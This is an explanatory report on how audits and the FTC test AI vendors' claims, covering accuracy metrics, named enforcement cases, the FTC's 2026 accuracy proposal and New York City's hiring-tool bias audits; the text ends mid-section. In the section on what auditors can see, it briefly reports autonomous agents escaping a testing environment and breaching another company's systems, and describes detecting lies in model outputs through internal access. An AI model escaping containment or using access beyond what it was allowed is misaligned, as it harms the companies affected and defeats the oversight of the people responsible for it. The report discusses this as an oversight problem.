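# Vendor Claims and Independent Audits of AI Products

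## What does it take for an audit to confirm a vendor's claim?

A vendor claim is a statement by the maker or seller of an artificial intelligence (AI) product about what the product does, how well, or how safely. For example, a company might claim that its program finds nine in ten tumours, that its hiring tool treats men and women alike, or that its chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon. Buyers can seldom check these claims themselves, and the company that tested the product profits from a good result.

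An independent test is any test by people whom the vendor neither employs nor directs. An audit is an independent test or review that compares a product or company with a stated claim or standard and reports the result. American carmakers, for example, must disclose the fuel economy of their vehicles, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses this comparison to introduce AI auditing. Checks on AI products are newer and more scattered. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, expects a company to have evidence for a claim when it makes the claim. New York City bars employers from using certain hiring software without a recent bias audit. Academics and journalists also test products on their own initiative.

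### What "98% accurate" leaves open

A hypothetical vendor advertises its software for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays as "98% accurate". An auditor needs five facts before testing the software.

To confirm a vendor's claim, an auditor needs to know which task, population and product version it refers to. Deciding whether a patient has tuberculosis is harder than deciding whether an X-ray looks odd enough for a second look, but a vendor's slogan could describe either task. The population matters because adults who arrive at a clinic with a bad cough differ from healthy job applicants. The version matters because the vendor may have measured last year's release and be selling this year's.

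An auditor also needs to know how the vendor defined a correct answer. The vendor could have compared the software with laboratory cultures or with the opinion of three radiologists, and the two will disagree about some patients. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that many researchers now call the authoritative answer the "reference standard" rather than the "gold standard", because it is often open to dispute. Finally, the auditor needs to know the threshold. Software like this usually gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score at which it raises an alert.

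*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), developed with more than 240 stakeholders, turns these questions into a checklist for medical researchers. Under STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence), researchers report the tool's intended use, where and when they found their participants, the software version, the reference standard and their reason for choosing it, and the cut-off for a positive result. They also state whether they fixed that cut-off in advance, because trying many cut-offs on the test data and publishing the best one can make the tool look more accurate than it is.

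### The measures, on one table of counts

Suppose the vendor tested the software on 10,000 clinic patients, of whom 1,000 had tuberculosis.

| | Has tuberculosis | Does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, 900 plus 8,900 out of 10,000, or 98%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, 8,900 of 9,000, or 98.9%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, 100 of 9,000, or 1.1%.

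So the claim of 98% accuracy establishes only that the software made 200 errors in total. Its sensitivity could be anywhere from 80%, if every error was a missed patient, to 100%, if every error was a false alarm. Software that never raised an alert would still be 90% accurate on these patients.

A vendor can also choose which measure to report. In *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) work through a study of 2,162 men tested using PSA density, which is the level of a blood marker for prostate cancer divided by the size of the prostate. At the study's chosen cut-off, the test caught 489 of 499 significant cancers, a sensitivity of 98%. It also raised a false alarm for 1,400 of the 1,663 men without one, so its specificity was 16%. Overall, the test was right about 752 men, an accuracy of 35%. A seller could truthfully advertise the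 98% without mentioning the other two figures.

The same test gives different results when the cut-off changes. Raising the cut-off from 0.08 to 0.15 lowered sensitivity to 72% and raised specificity to 57%. With a cut-off of 0.05, sensitivity was 99.6% and specificity was 3%. Each threshold produces its own table of counts, as *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes for AI scores.

The AUC, or "area under the curve", summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a random true case scores above a random non-case. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.6, and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking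 gives 1. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes that the AUC doesn't depend on a particular operating point. That helps in comparing products, but a clinic estimating its weekly false alarms still needs to know the threshold.

### The same tool where the disease is rare

Now a city buys the software to screen 10,000 people from the general population, of whom 10 have tuberculosis. The version and threshold stay the same, and we assume that sensitivity and specificity do too.

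| Setting | True cases | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 98% |
| City screening | 10 | 9 | 111 | 7.5% | 98.9% |

In the clinic nine alerts in ten are right. In the city more than nine in ten are wrong, simply because there are so many more healthy people for the 1.1% false positive rate to act on. Statisticians call the share of alerts that are true the positive predictive value. Monaghan and colleagues give the formula, in which prevalence is the share of people who have the condition:

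positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For the city that is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.0111), or 0.075.

But accuracy rose, so a vendor could move from clinics to mass screening and truthfully advertise a higher number. Software that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate in mass screening. The assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay constant needs care. Monaghan and colleagues treat both as stable properties of a test but concede that study design and population can shift them in practice. Screening may well find milder disease, which is harder to see on an X-ray.

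Whether 7.5% is good enough depends on what follows an alert. Running 120 cheap laboratory tests to find nine of ten patients may be worthwhile, but performing 120 surgeries to find them is not. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity. Assessors have to justify the evidence they require based on the claim, how severe the errors are, who bears them, whether anyone can reverse the harm, and what the alternatives are.

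### Claims of different kinds

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can bear on. It adds that some important claims cannot be verified. What counts as evidence varies a good deal with the kind of claim.

The tables above test a *performance* claim, which is about how often the tool is right, while a *fairness* claim compares groups. The vendor's 90% sensitivity could be an average of 95% for men and 85% for women, and the totals would not show the difference. Equal sensitivity is only one meaning of fairness. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measure another, the gap between two groups in a model's average prediction. If one group has more tuberculosis than the other, a tool that catches cases equally well in both will show such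 a gap. An auditor can therefore check a fairness claim only once the vendor has named the measure and the groups.

A claim of *benefit* is about what happens to people who use the product. Software can read X-rays accurately and still help no one if doctors ignore its alerts or patients never return for treatment. The natural test is a randomised trial, which assigns the software to clinics at random. A trial of one version in one population does not by itself establish the effect of another version in another population. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers against writing that AI "causes improvement" without specifying the treatment, the quantity estimated and the study period.

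*Safety* claims are hard to test because they are often about the absence of harm. If an auditor tries 1,000 typical requests and sees no dangerous answer, the true failure rate for such requests is probably below about 0.3%. But that result is only weak evidence that the product would withstand an attacker who searches for a single request that works.

*Process* claims describe what the company did, such as having three radiologists label every image or a committee approve the release. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is a process claim. *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the management-system standards that third-party audits support. A certified company has shown an auditor that its management system meets the standard, but its X-ray software may still miss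 one patient in five.

Vendors sometimes respond to a complaint about one issue with a claim about another. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI, for example, faced legal actions over how it had obtained images of people's faces. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the company's description of itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a civil-liberties group's test method.

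### Who does the auditing

Raji and colleagues describe three conventional types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner, such as a hospital buying the X-ray software, examines it or hires someone to. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines it, usually against existing standards. One of their examples is the US Food and Drug Administration reviewing a medical AI tool before it reaches the market. They note that work by academics and journalists conventionally doesn't count as an audit, although it has exposed many of the worst failures. The broader definition given earlier includes that work and excludes a vendor's checks on itself.

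Raji and colleagues also distinguish internal from external oversight by whether the examiner has a direct employment or contractual tie to the company. If a vendor hires and pays a consultant from a separate firm, some people would call the audit third-party. But because the consultant has a contract with the vendor, the same audit may not qualify as external.

Other authorities use these terms differently. Cen and Alur reserve "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired and call hired consultants "external", the reverse of the usage just described. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), classes an audit "by, or on behalf of" the organisation as first-party, and ANSI states that this can include outside consultants. The same audit by a hired consultant can therefore be called third-party, external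 or first-party, so readers of a press release announcing a "third-party audit" still have to find out who hired the auditor.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, replace the labels with a four-level scale. At the lowest level, a team reviews its own work. At the second, the reviewers are colleagues who answer to the same managers. At the third, the audited company pays an outside firm. At the highest, someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who can enforce a right of access. They write that most third-party audits of algorithms are at the third level.

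### What the auditor can see

An outside auditor can at least use public advertisements, manuals, and studies, along with any product outputs that have been made public. These are often enough to show that a claim is vague or that two of the vendor's documents are inconsistent. Rebuilding the table of counts usually requires more than public material.

An auditor with a customer account can feed the product X-rays with known answers and count the results. Specialists call this black-box access. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car and argue that auditors should always have at least this much access, because it provides evidence about the actual product. The same training data can produce many different models, so an auditor who sees only the data, or only the training method, cannot tell how the finished system behaves.

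An auditor with internal data, such as the vendor's test set and its logs of real use, can trace where the 98% came from. For example, the auditor can check whether some patients appeared in both the training and the test images, or whether the vendor dropped the blurry X-rays. An auditor with only a customer account cannot check either.

The fullest access covers both the model and the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines "white-box" access as a view of all the model's internal components, including its weights (the numbers it learns in training), architecture and training data, and calls partial views "gray-box". The paper's list of what companies could open to auditors also includes board minutes, approval emails and staff interviews, which are the natural evidence for claims about a company's processes.

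How much an audit gains from seeing inside a model depends on what it is checking. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, their number of queries and how much of the model's interior they could see. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating a fairness gap in simple classifiers. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the answer to one input as the answer to another. When the task was to detect lies in the replies of four large language models, the crucial difference was between seeing no internal layers and seeing one.

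Their paper also describes how limited an outside investigation may be. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

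### Four outcomes

A claim is *confirmed* when it holds as stated. For the X-ray software, that means an independent team runs the advertised version at the advertised threshold on the kind of patients the vendor named and gets a result compatible with 98%. A claim is *narrowed* when it holds only within limits the vendor did not mention, for instance in adults but not in children. It is *contradicted* when it fails under the vendor's own conditions, for instance if the team reproduces them and finds 85%. It is *untestable*, though it may still be true, when nobody can check it with the access available, for instance because the vendor will not disclose the threshold or because "world-class" has no measurable meaning.

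The size of the test limits which of these verdicts an auditor can reach. Getting 98 out of 100 X-rays right is consistent with a true accuracy from about 93% to above 99%. If those 100 patients came from the clinic, about ten would have tuberculosis, and catching nine of those ten is consistent with a sensitivity from roughly 60% to 98%. An auditor would have to test about 100,000 people from the city's population to see 100 cases.

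Confirming a claim also shows only that it is true as worded. In the city screening, "98% accurate" is true, and an auditor would have to confirm it, even though 111 of the 120 people flagged are healthy. Brundage and colleagues give the extreme example of a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before releasing a system. Verifying that claim has little value, so they want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a product changes, and propose that it expire automatically once its key assumptions no longer hold.

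## What has the Federal Trade Commission found when it examined AI claims?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has accused several companies of overstating what their AI can do. Most of them have settled, so the record consists mainly of allegations that no court has tested. The allegations are still informative, because the FTC can demand internal documents that few outside testers see, and its complaints quote the advertisements word for word. But the legal question in a case differs from the question an auditor would try to answer, which limits what the case can establish about a product.

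### Section 5 and the substantiation rule

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC defined deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their decisions. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) applies this definition to AI. Sayyed, a former head of the agency's policy planning office, notes that a company's motive is irrelevant, so even an honest mistake can be deceptive. A misleading headline is still deceptive if the correction is buried in the terms of service. The law allows puffery, meaning boasts that nobody could test or would take literally. Sayyed counts "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, but a figure like 98.3% clearly isn't.

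The substantiation rule, which matters more in the AI cases, requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC announced the rule in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment and restated it in a 1984 policy statement. How much evidence a seller needs depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. A seller who advertises a particular kind of proof, such as a clinical trial, must have that proof.

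Suppose the X-ray vendor from the previous section had made up its 98% figure, and a hospital later tested the software and measured 98%. An auditor would record the claim as confirmed, but the FTC could still bring a case. A claim is "unsubstantiated" if the vendor had no evidence for it when it was published, and the FTC does not have to test the product to show that.

### How a case ends

The commissioners issue a complaint when they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, a much lower standard than proof, and they think a case would serve the public interest. If the company agrees to settle, the FTC publishes a proposed consent order, takes comments for 30 days and then votes on a final version. The final order has the force of law, and each violation can cost the company up to $53,088 at the 2025 rate. The agency can also file its case in federal court, where a judge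 signs the agreed order. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining consent decree*, writes that such court orders end the case without a trial or an admission but bind the defendant like any judgment.

Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of litigation, so a settlement is weak evidence that every allegation was right. It is stronger evidence when the complaint cites figures that anyone can look up, as the FTC's complaint against Workado did.

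### Workado's 98.3%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI program had written a text. On its website, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy on writing from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other systems, and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. Unlimited use cost $49 a month.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces the number to students in Norway who built the AI model inside Workado's product for an undergraduate thesis. They named it RoBERTa-academic-detector and posted it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. They then tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, all kept out of the training data, and published all the results.

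Workado advertised the figure for academic text to marketers and copywriters. It ran no tests on the kind of writing its customers submitted. The students' results for non-academic text were much worse, with a best accuracy of 74.5% on a mix of human and AI writing. The model correctly labelled only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC confused the tool's sensitivity with its accuracy when it announced the case in April 2025. Its press release gave 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose text, and the head of its consumer protection bureau compared the product to a coin toss. The tool's sensitivity is 53.2%, and its accuracy, as the FTC's complaint defines the word, is 74.5%.

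The difference matters a good deal to anyone whose writing the tool checks. Neither the advertisement nor the press release gave the tool's specificity, which is the share of human texts that it does not flag as AI. The specificity can be inferred if both published figures came from the same test and that test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, but the complaint confirms neither assumption. With 1,000 of each, the counts would be as follows.

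| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged as AI | 532 | 42 | 574 |
| Passed as human | 468 | 958 | 1,426 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

An accuracy of 74.5% means 1,490 correct answers out of 2,000. The tool correctly identified 532 AI texts, so the other 958 correct answers must be human texts. If the test was split evenly between AI and human texts, specificity would be about 96%. The tool would have wrongly flagged 42 human texts, compared with about 500 for a coin flip. But if only 40% of the texts were AI-written, the same overall accuracy and AI detection rate would imply a specificity of about 89%.

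The tool is still unreliable. If a teacher ran 1,000 essays through it and AI had written 50 of them, at these rates it would catch about 27 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 40 of the 950 written by students, so most of the students flagged would be innocent. The FTC mentions wrongly accused students in its complaint, but the figure it publicised measures missed AI text, not false accusations.

The press release also attributed the 53% to "independent testing". The students were independent of Workado, so their work meets this report's definition of an independent test, but they were testing their own model. The FTC reports no test of its own. It contributed a comparison between an advertisement and a web page that had been public all along.

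The students' results narrowed the range of text that Workado's claim covers. The 98.3% figure may well hold for ChatGPT's imitations of research abstracts, and the FTC never disputed this, but it fails for the blog posts and marketing copy that Workado's customers wanted to check.

The commissioners approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. According to the FTC's announcement, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The announcement doesn't mention a requirement for an outside test, and Workado can advertise the results of its own test if the test is sound.

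### IntelliVision and the government's face tests

IntelliVision sells facial recognition software used in home security systems. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, was trained on millions of faces, performed with "zero gender or racial bias", and could not be fooled by a photo or video. The FTC challenged all four claims in December 2024.

The FTC could check the accuracy claim against an existing benchmark. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, has tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on private photographs, such as visa pictures and police mugshots, so that nobody can train on the test data. In the simplest version, the software compares two photographs and determines whether they show the same person. NIST counts false matches,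 where the software identifies two different people as the same person, and false non-matches, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. It publishes the results for every algorithm by name. Few other AI products have an ongoing test that runs competing vendors' software on the same hidden data.

IntelliVision's software was not among the hundred best algorithms in NIST's tests, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). That contradicts the claim of "one of the highest", assuming a reasonable buyer would expect such a product to rank in the top hundred. It does not show that the software was inaccurate, because a product can make few mistakes and still rank low in a strong field.

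On the training claim, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had used pictures of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those pictures by computer. A company might reach "millions" by counting the variants, but they add no new people. On spoofing, the FTC alleged only that IntelliVision had too little evidence for a categorical claim. The case did not establish whether photographs can fool the software.

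The bias claim raised the hardest question, which was whether a difference in error rates amounts to bias. The FTC alleged that the software's error rates differed substantially by sex and race. Such differences are common in this technology. In a 2019 report on 189 algorithms, NIST found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for some groups as for others.

Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted for the complaint but refused to say that unequal error rates make a system biased. He wrote that this is one definition of bias, and that others depend on whether the developers meant to discriminate, how hard they tried to avoid disparities, or whether the disparities reflect something real in the data. He thought the definition was open to philosophical and political dispute and did not want the FTC to settle it in a consent order.

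Ferguson supported the charge anyway, because IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without defining it. Under the FTC's 1984 statement on substantiation, a seller should expect the reasonable interpretations of its advertisement and needs evidence for each of them. A reasonable customer could take "zero bias" to mean equal error rates, which the software did not have. This reasoning is useful well beyond this case. An auditor usually has to call a fairness claim this vague untestable, but Ferguson's rule holds the vendor responsible for the vagueness. Claiming "zero" was also reckless, since a large enough test of any face recognition system is likely to find some gap.

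All five commissioners voted for the settlement with IntelliVision. The company may no longer make claims about accuracy, lack of bias or resistance to spoofing unless competent and reliable testing supports them.

### Evolv and the missed knife

Evolv Technologies makes walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. Schools account for half its business, and by November 2024 its Express scanner was in more than 800 schools. According to the FTC, the company claimed that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, be faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%.

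In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, and someone used the knife to stab a student. School officials then raised the machine's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. A more sensitive scanner catches more weapons but also stops more people who carry a laptop or a water bottle, which is the same trade-off that the choice of threshold created for the X-ray software.

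The FTC's release does not define the 50%. It probably means that about half the people walking through set off a false alarm. If it meant that half of all alarms were false, the other half would be real weapons, which is hard to believe of a school. At the likelier rate, a school of 1,000 students would have about 500 needless searches every morning. In 2023 Evolv introduced another setting to find more knives, and warned customers that it would still miss some, raise more false alarms and perhaps need more staff. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, and these additions make the scanners seem much like the metal detectors that Evolv said they would replace.

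One missed knife contradicts a promise to detect *all* weapons, but it gives almost no information about how often the scanner misses them. To estimate that rate, an auditor would have to carry known weapons through the scanner many times at a fixed setting and count the alarms that ordinary bags set off.

PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector* reports that Evolv was pleased that the agency had not disputed the "fundamental effectiveness" of its scanners, and that the company saw the case as a complaint about marketing. That description is fair, since the FTC challenged Evolv's claims and the settlement left the scanners on sale. But the FTC's silence on whether the scanners work is not an endorsement.

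The FTC sued Evolv in federal court in Massachusetts. Under the settlement, Evolv had to let certain schools cancel multi-year contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It also may not misrepresent its detection rates, its false alarms, or the results of any testing.

### Two claims with no public test behind them

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a "robot lawyer" and told customers that its AI could draft valid legal documents and replace a human attorney. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched the work of a lawyer, and that it employed no lawyers who could have judged it. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the limits of the service. The FTC's order is dated January 14, 2025.

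The DoNotPay case is a clear example of the substantiation rule, because the company made a comparative claim without testing it. The FTC did not need to have lawyers grade a sample of DoNotPay's documents, and it did not show that they were bad. The case does not prove that AI cannot do legal work, since the FTC did not test that.

Texas used its own law on deceptive trade practices against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that an AI system makes up, which here would mean false information in a patient's summary. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the software. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have broken the law. He announced a settlement in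 September 2024, with no fine.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. No public evidence settles the dispute. Testing a rate that low would require checking a very large number of summaries, and a reader would first have to know which errors Pieces counted as severe and who counted them.

The settlement addresses that problem directly. When Pieces advertises a performance metric, it must either state what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. If it chooses disclosure, it does not have to let anyone else test the product. The FTC's orders against Workado and IntelliVision require evidence but do not offer this choice. If Pieces chooses an audit, it would select and pay the auditor, which puts the arrangement on the third of Ghanem and Al-Bander's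 four levels, below an audit by someone an outside body appoints.

### Selling AI that was not there

In 2023 Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster, began offering small businesses a service called "Active Listening". Cox claimed that AI picked out relevant conversations through people's phones, televisions and smart speakers, so that a local business could advertise to anyone nearby who had just mentioned needing its product. Cox's staff asked customers, "Where do you want us to listen?" When customers doubted this was possible, the staff named Google, Amazon and Samsung among the sources of the voice data.

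The FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* alleges that Cox used no voice data and was instead reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and that the people on the lists lived all over the country. Cox had also told customers that the people it claimed to overhear had opted in by accepting the terms of service on their devices. When the FTC announced the settlement in May 2026, it said that accepting those terms was not consent and that the service would have broken the law if it had worked.

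The FTC accused Workado of making a claim that was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, which leaves open how well the tool performs. The charge against Cox omits "unsubstantiated" and alleges only that its claims were false or misleading. It doesn't address accuracy because there was no listening system to measure.

The FTC (2026) announced the final orders on August 27. Cox will pay $880,000, and two marketing firms that worked with it, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, will pay $25,000 each. The money is meant for the small businesses that bought the service. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the order generally lasts 20 years and that Cox admitted no wrongdoing. Cox blamed marketing materials from an outside vendor. This is no defence under Section 5, though it may explain how the claims came about. A business that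 resells someone else's AI has to check the claims it repeats.

Another group of cases concerns promises about earnings more than claims about software. The FTC sued Click Profit, which sold online stores that AI would supposedly help make profitable. Growth Cave sold courses and software that promised an easy income. Air AI sold a program that was supposed to take over phone calls from human staff, and according to the FTC, the company also misled entrepreneurs about what they could earn with it. Some lost as much as $250,000.

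The central claim in the business-opportunity cases is a forecast of the buyer's earnings. These forecasts were false mainly for reasons other than the chatbot's quality, and a good chatbot would not have made them true. Air AI is harder to classify because buyers were also paying for software that had to work. Most of these cases do not belong in a count of how often AI products fail to match their advertising, and leaving them out changes the count considerably. The FTC announced five cases in September 2024 when it launched Operation AI Comply, its campaign against deceptive AI claims. Three were business-opportunity schemes, and only DoNotPay depended on how well an AI product did its job. The FTC also picks targets it already suspects, so its cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the industry.

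### The order the FTC took back

The fifth of those cases was against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, among other things. The FTC objected that people could use it to post fake reviews. Rytr accepted a consent order in 2024.

Ferguson dissented, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. As Zweifel-Keegan summarises the argument in *A view from DC*, the FTC can call a practice unfair under Section 5 only if it proves a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and the mere possibility that customers will misuse a general-purpose tool does not meet that test. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", as quoted in BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman.

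The FTC continued to pursue false AI claims under its new leadership, with the final Workado order in August 2025 and the Cox orders a year later. Meuti (2025), in *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration*, likewise concluded that the campaign had proved durable. The Rytr case doesn't contradict this, because the FTC had never accused Rytr of exaggerating what its product could do, only of selling a product that did it too easily.

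### The July 2026 proposal on accuracy

The FTC next took a more contentious step, proposing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1 by a vote of 2 to 0. The statement responds to a December 2025 order from President Trump, which directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

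The FTC (2026) argues that consumers expect the best answer an AI system can give because companies market their systems as useful and truthful. On this view, a company deceives consumers if it secretly steers answers toward some other goal, such as an ideological one. The FTC says state laws may pressure companies to do this, and gives Colorado's AI law as an example. That law can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. In the FTC's view, federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the two conflict. Rozen and Godoy (2026) write in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that a company that trains its chatbot not to discriminate could breach Section 5.

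The proposal would not treat ordinary errors as deception, such as when a chatbot makes something up because of the limits of the technology. But the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) points out that a company could still be liable for overstating how rarely its system makes mistakes. That liability comes from the old substantiation rule, which would cover a claim like the one Pieces made.

Sayyed supports the FTC's use of Section 5 against express claims about what an AI product can do, but objects that the proposal extends it to a promise no company has made. The FTC combines several companies' slogans, many of them puffery, into a single industry-wide promise of the best possible output. Under the FTC's own 1983 statement, an implied claim that is not plain from the advertisement itself requires outside evidence of what consumers understood, such as a survey. The proposal does cite a finding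 that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. This finding shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how companies train them.

Sayyed also objects that the only evidence for secret steering is one news story about an employee's remarks, which is weak support from an agency that requires others to have a reasonable basis for their claims. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains more bluntly that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. This seems the most damaging criticism, because the proposal has nothing comparable to the evidence in the Workado case, where the FTC could point to one number on a website and a different number in the test results.

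Other critics dispute the proposed policy's idea of accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that correcting a system's bias makes it less accurate. A biased system may be wrong more often about some people, so reducing the bias would also reduce the errors. Sayyed adds that many requests have no accurate answer. An auditor can check whether a chatbot gets a date right, but there is no reference standard for advice about a marriage. In 2024 Ferguson would not let the FTC define "bias" because the word was open to dispute. "Accuracy" is about as disputable on political questions, yet the agency, with Ferguson as chairman, bases a theory of liability on the word without defining it.

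EFF (2026), a digital-rights group writing with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, also argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the FTC's worry about state laws but urges the agency to show restraint with its own powers. Sayyed doubts that the state laws create a conflict at all. A company could adjust its system to comply with Colorado's law and tell its users that it has done so, and the FTC accepts that a clear and prominent disclosure changes what consumers expect.

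If the FTC did enforce the theory, it would need different evidence from the kind it used against Workado or IntelliVision. Tests can show that a chatbot gives slanted answers but cannot easily show that its developer intended the slant, so investigators would have to read training instructions and internal messages.

The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and the agency appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would only state how the agency interprets Section 5, and courts would not have to accept that interpretation.

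## What do New York City's required bias audits show about hiring tools?

The FTC chooses which companies to pursue and acts after they have made a claim. New York City instead requires testing before use for one type of product. Since July 2023, an employer there may not use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. Such a law could produce comparable test results for good products as well as suspect ones, which the FTC's cases cannot. So far the published results are few and hard to interpret, largely because of how the city defined the test and who it lets decide when one is required.

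### Which tools the law covers, and who decides

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates "automated employment decision tools". The City Council passed it in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) then wrote detailed rules and began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in screening people for a job or promotion. A program that ranks applicants' résumés can qualify, but spam filters and software that searches for promising people who have not yet applied do not.

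DCWP's rules narrowed the word "substantially" to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way, including by a person. So the law doesn't cover an employer that treats the output as one of four equally important factors.

Each employer judges for itself whether it needs an audit, and it does not have to report that judgement to anyone. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers could use an identical model and only one would need an audit, because they give its score different weight in their decisions. A job applicant cannot see how much weight an employer gives the score.

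The legal duty also falls on the employer rather than the vendor, although the vendor usually understands the software far better. A vendor may arrange an audit and share it with its customers. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor, although one of them is normally the auditor's client. DCWP does not approve auditors.

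### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects people, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

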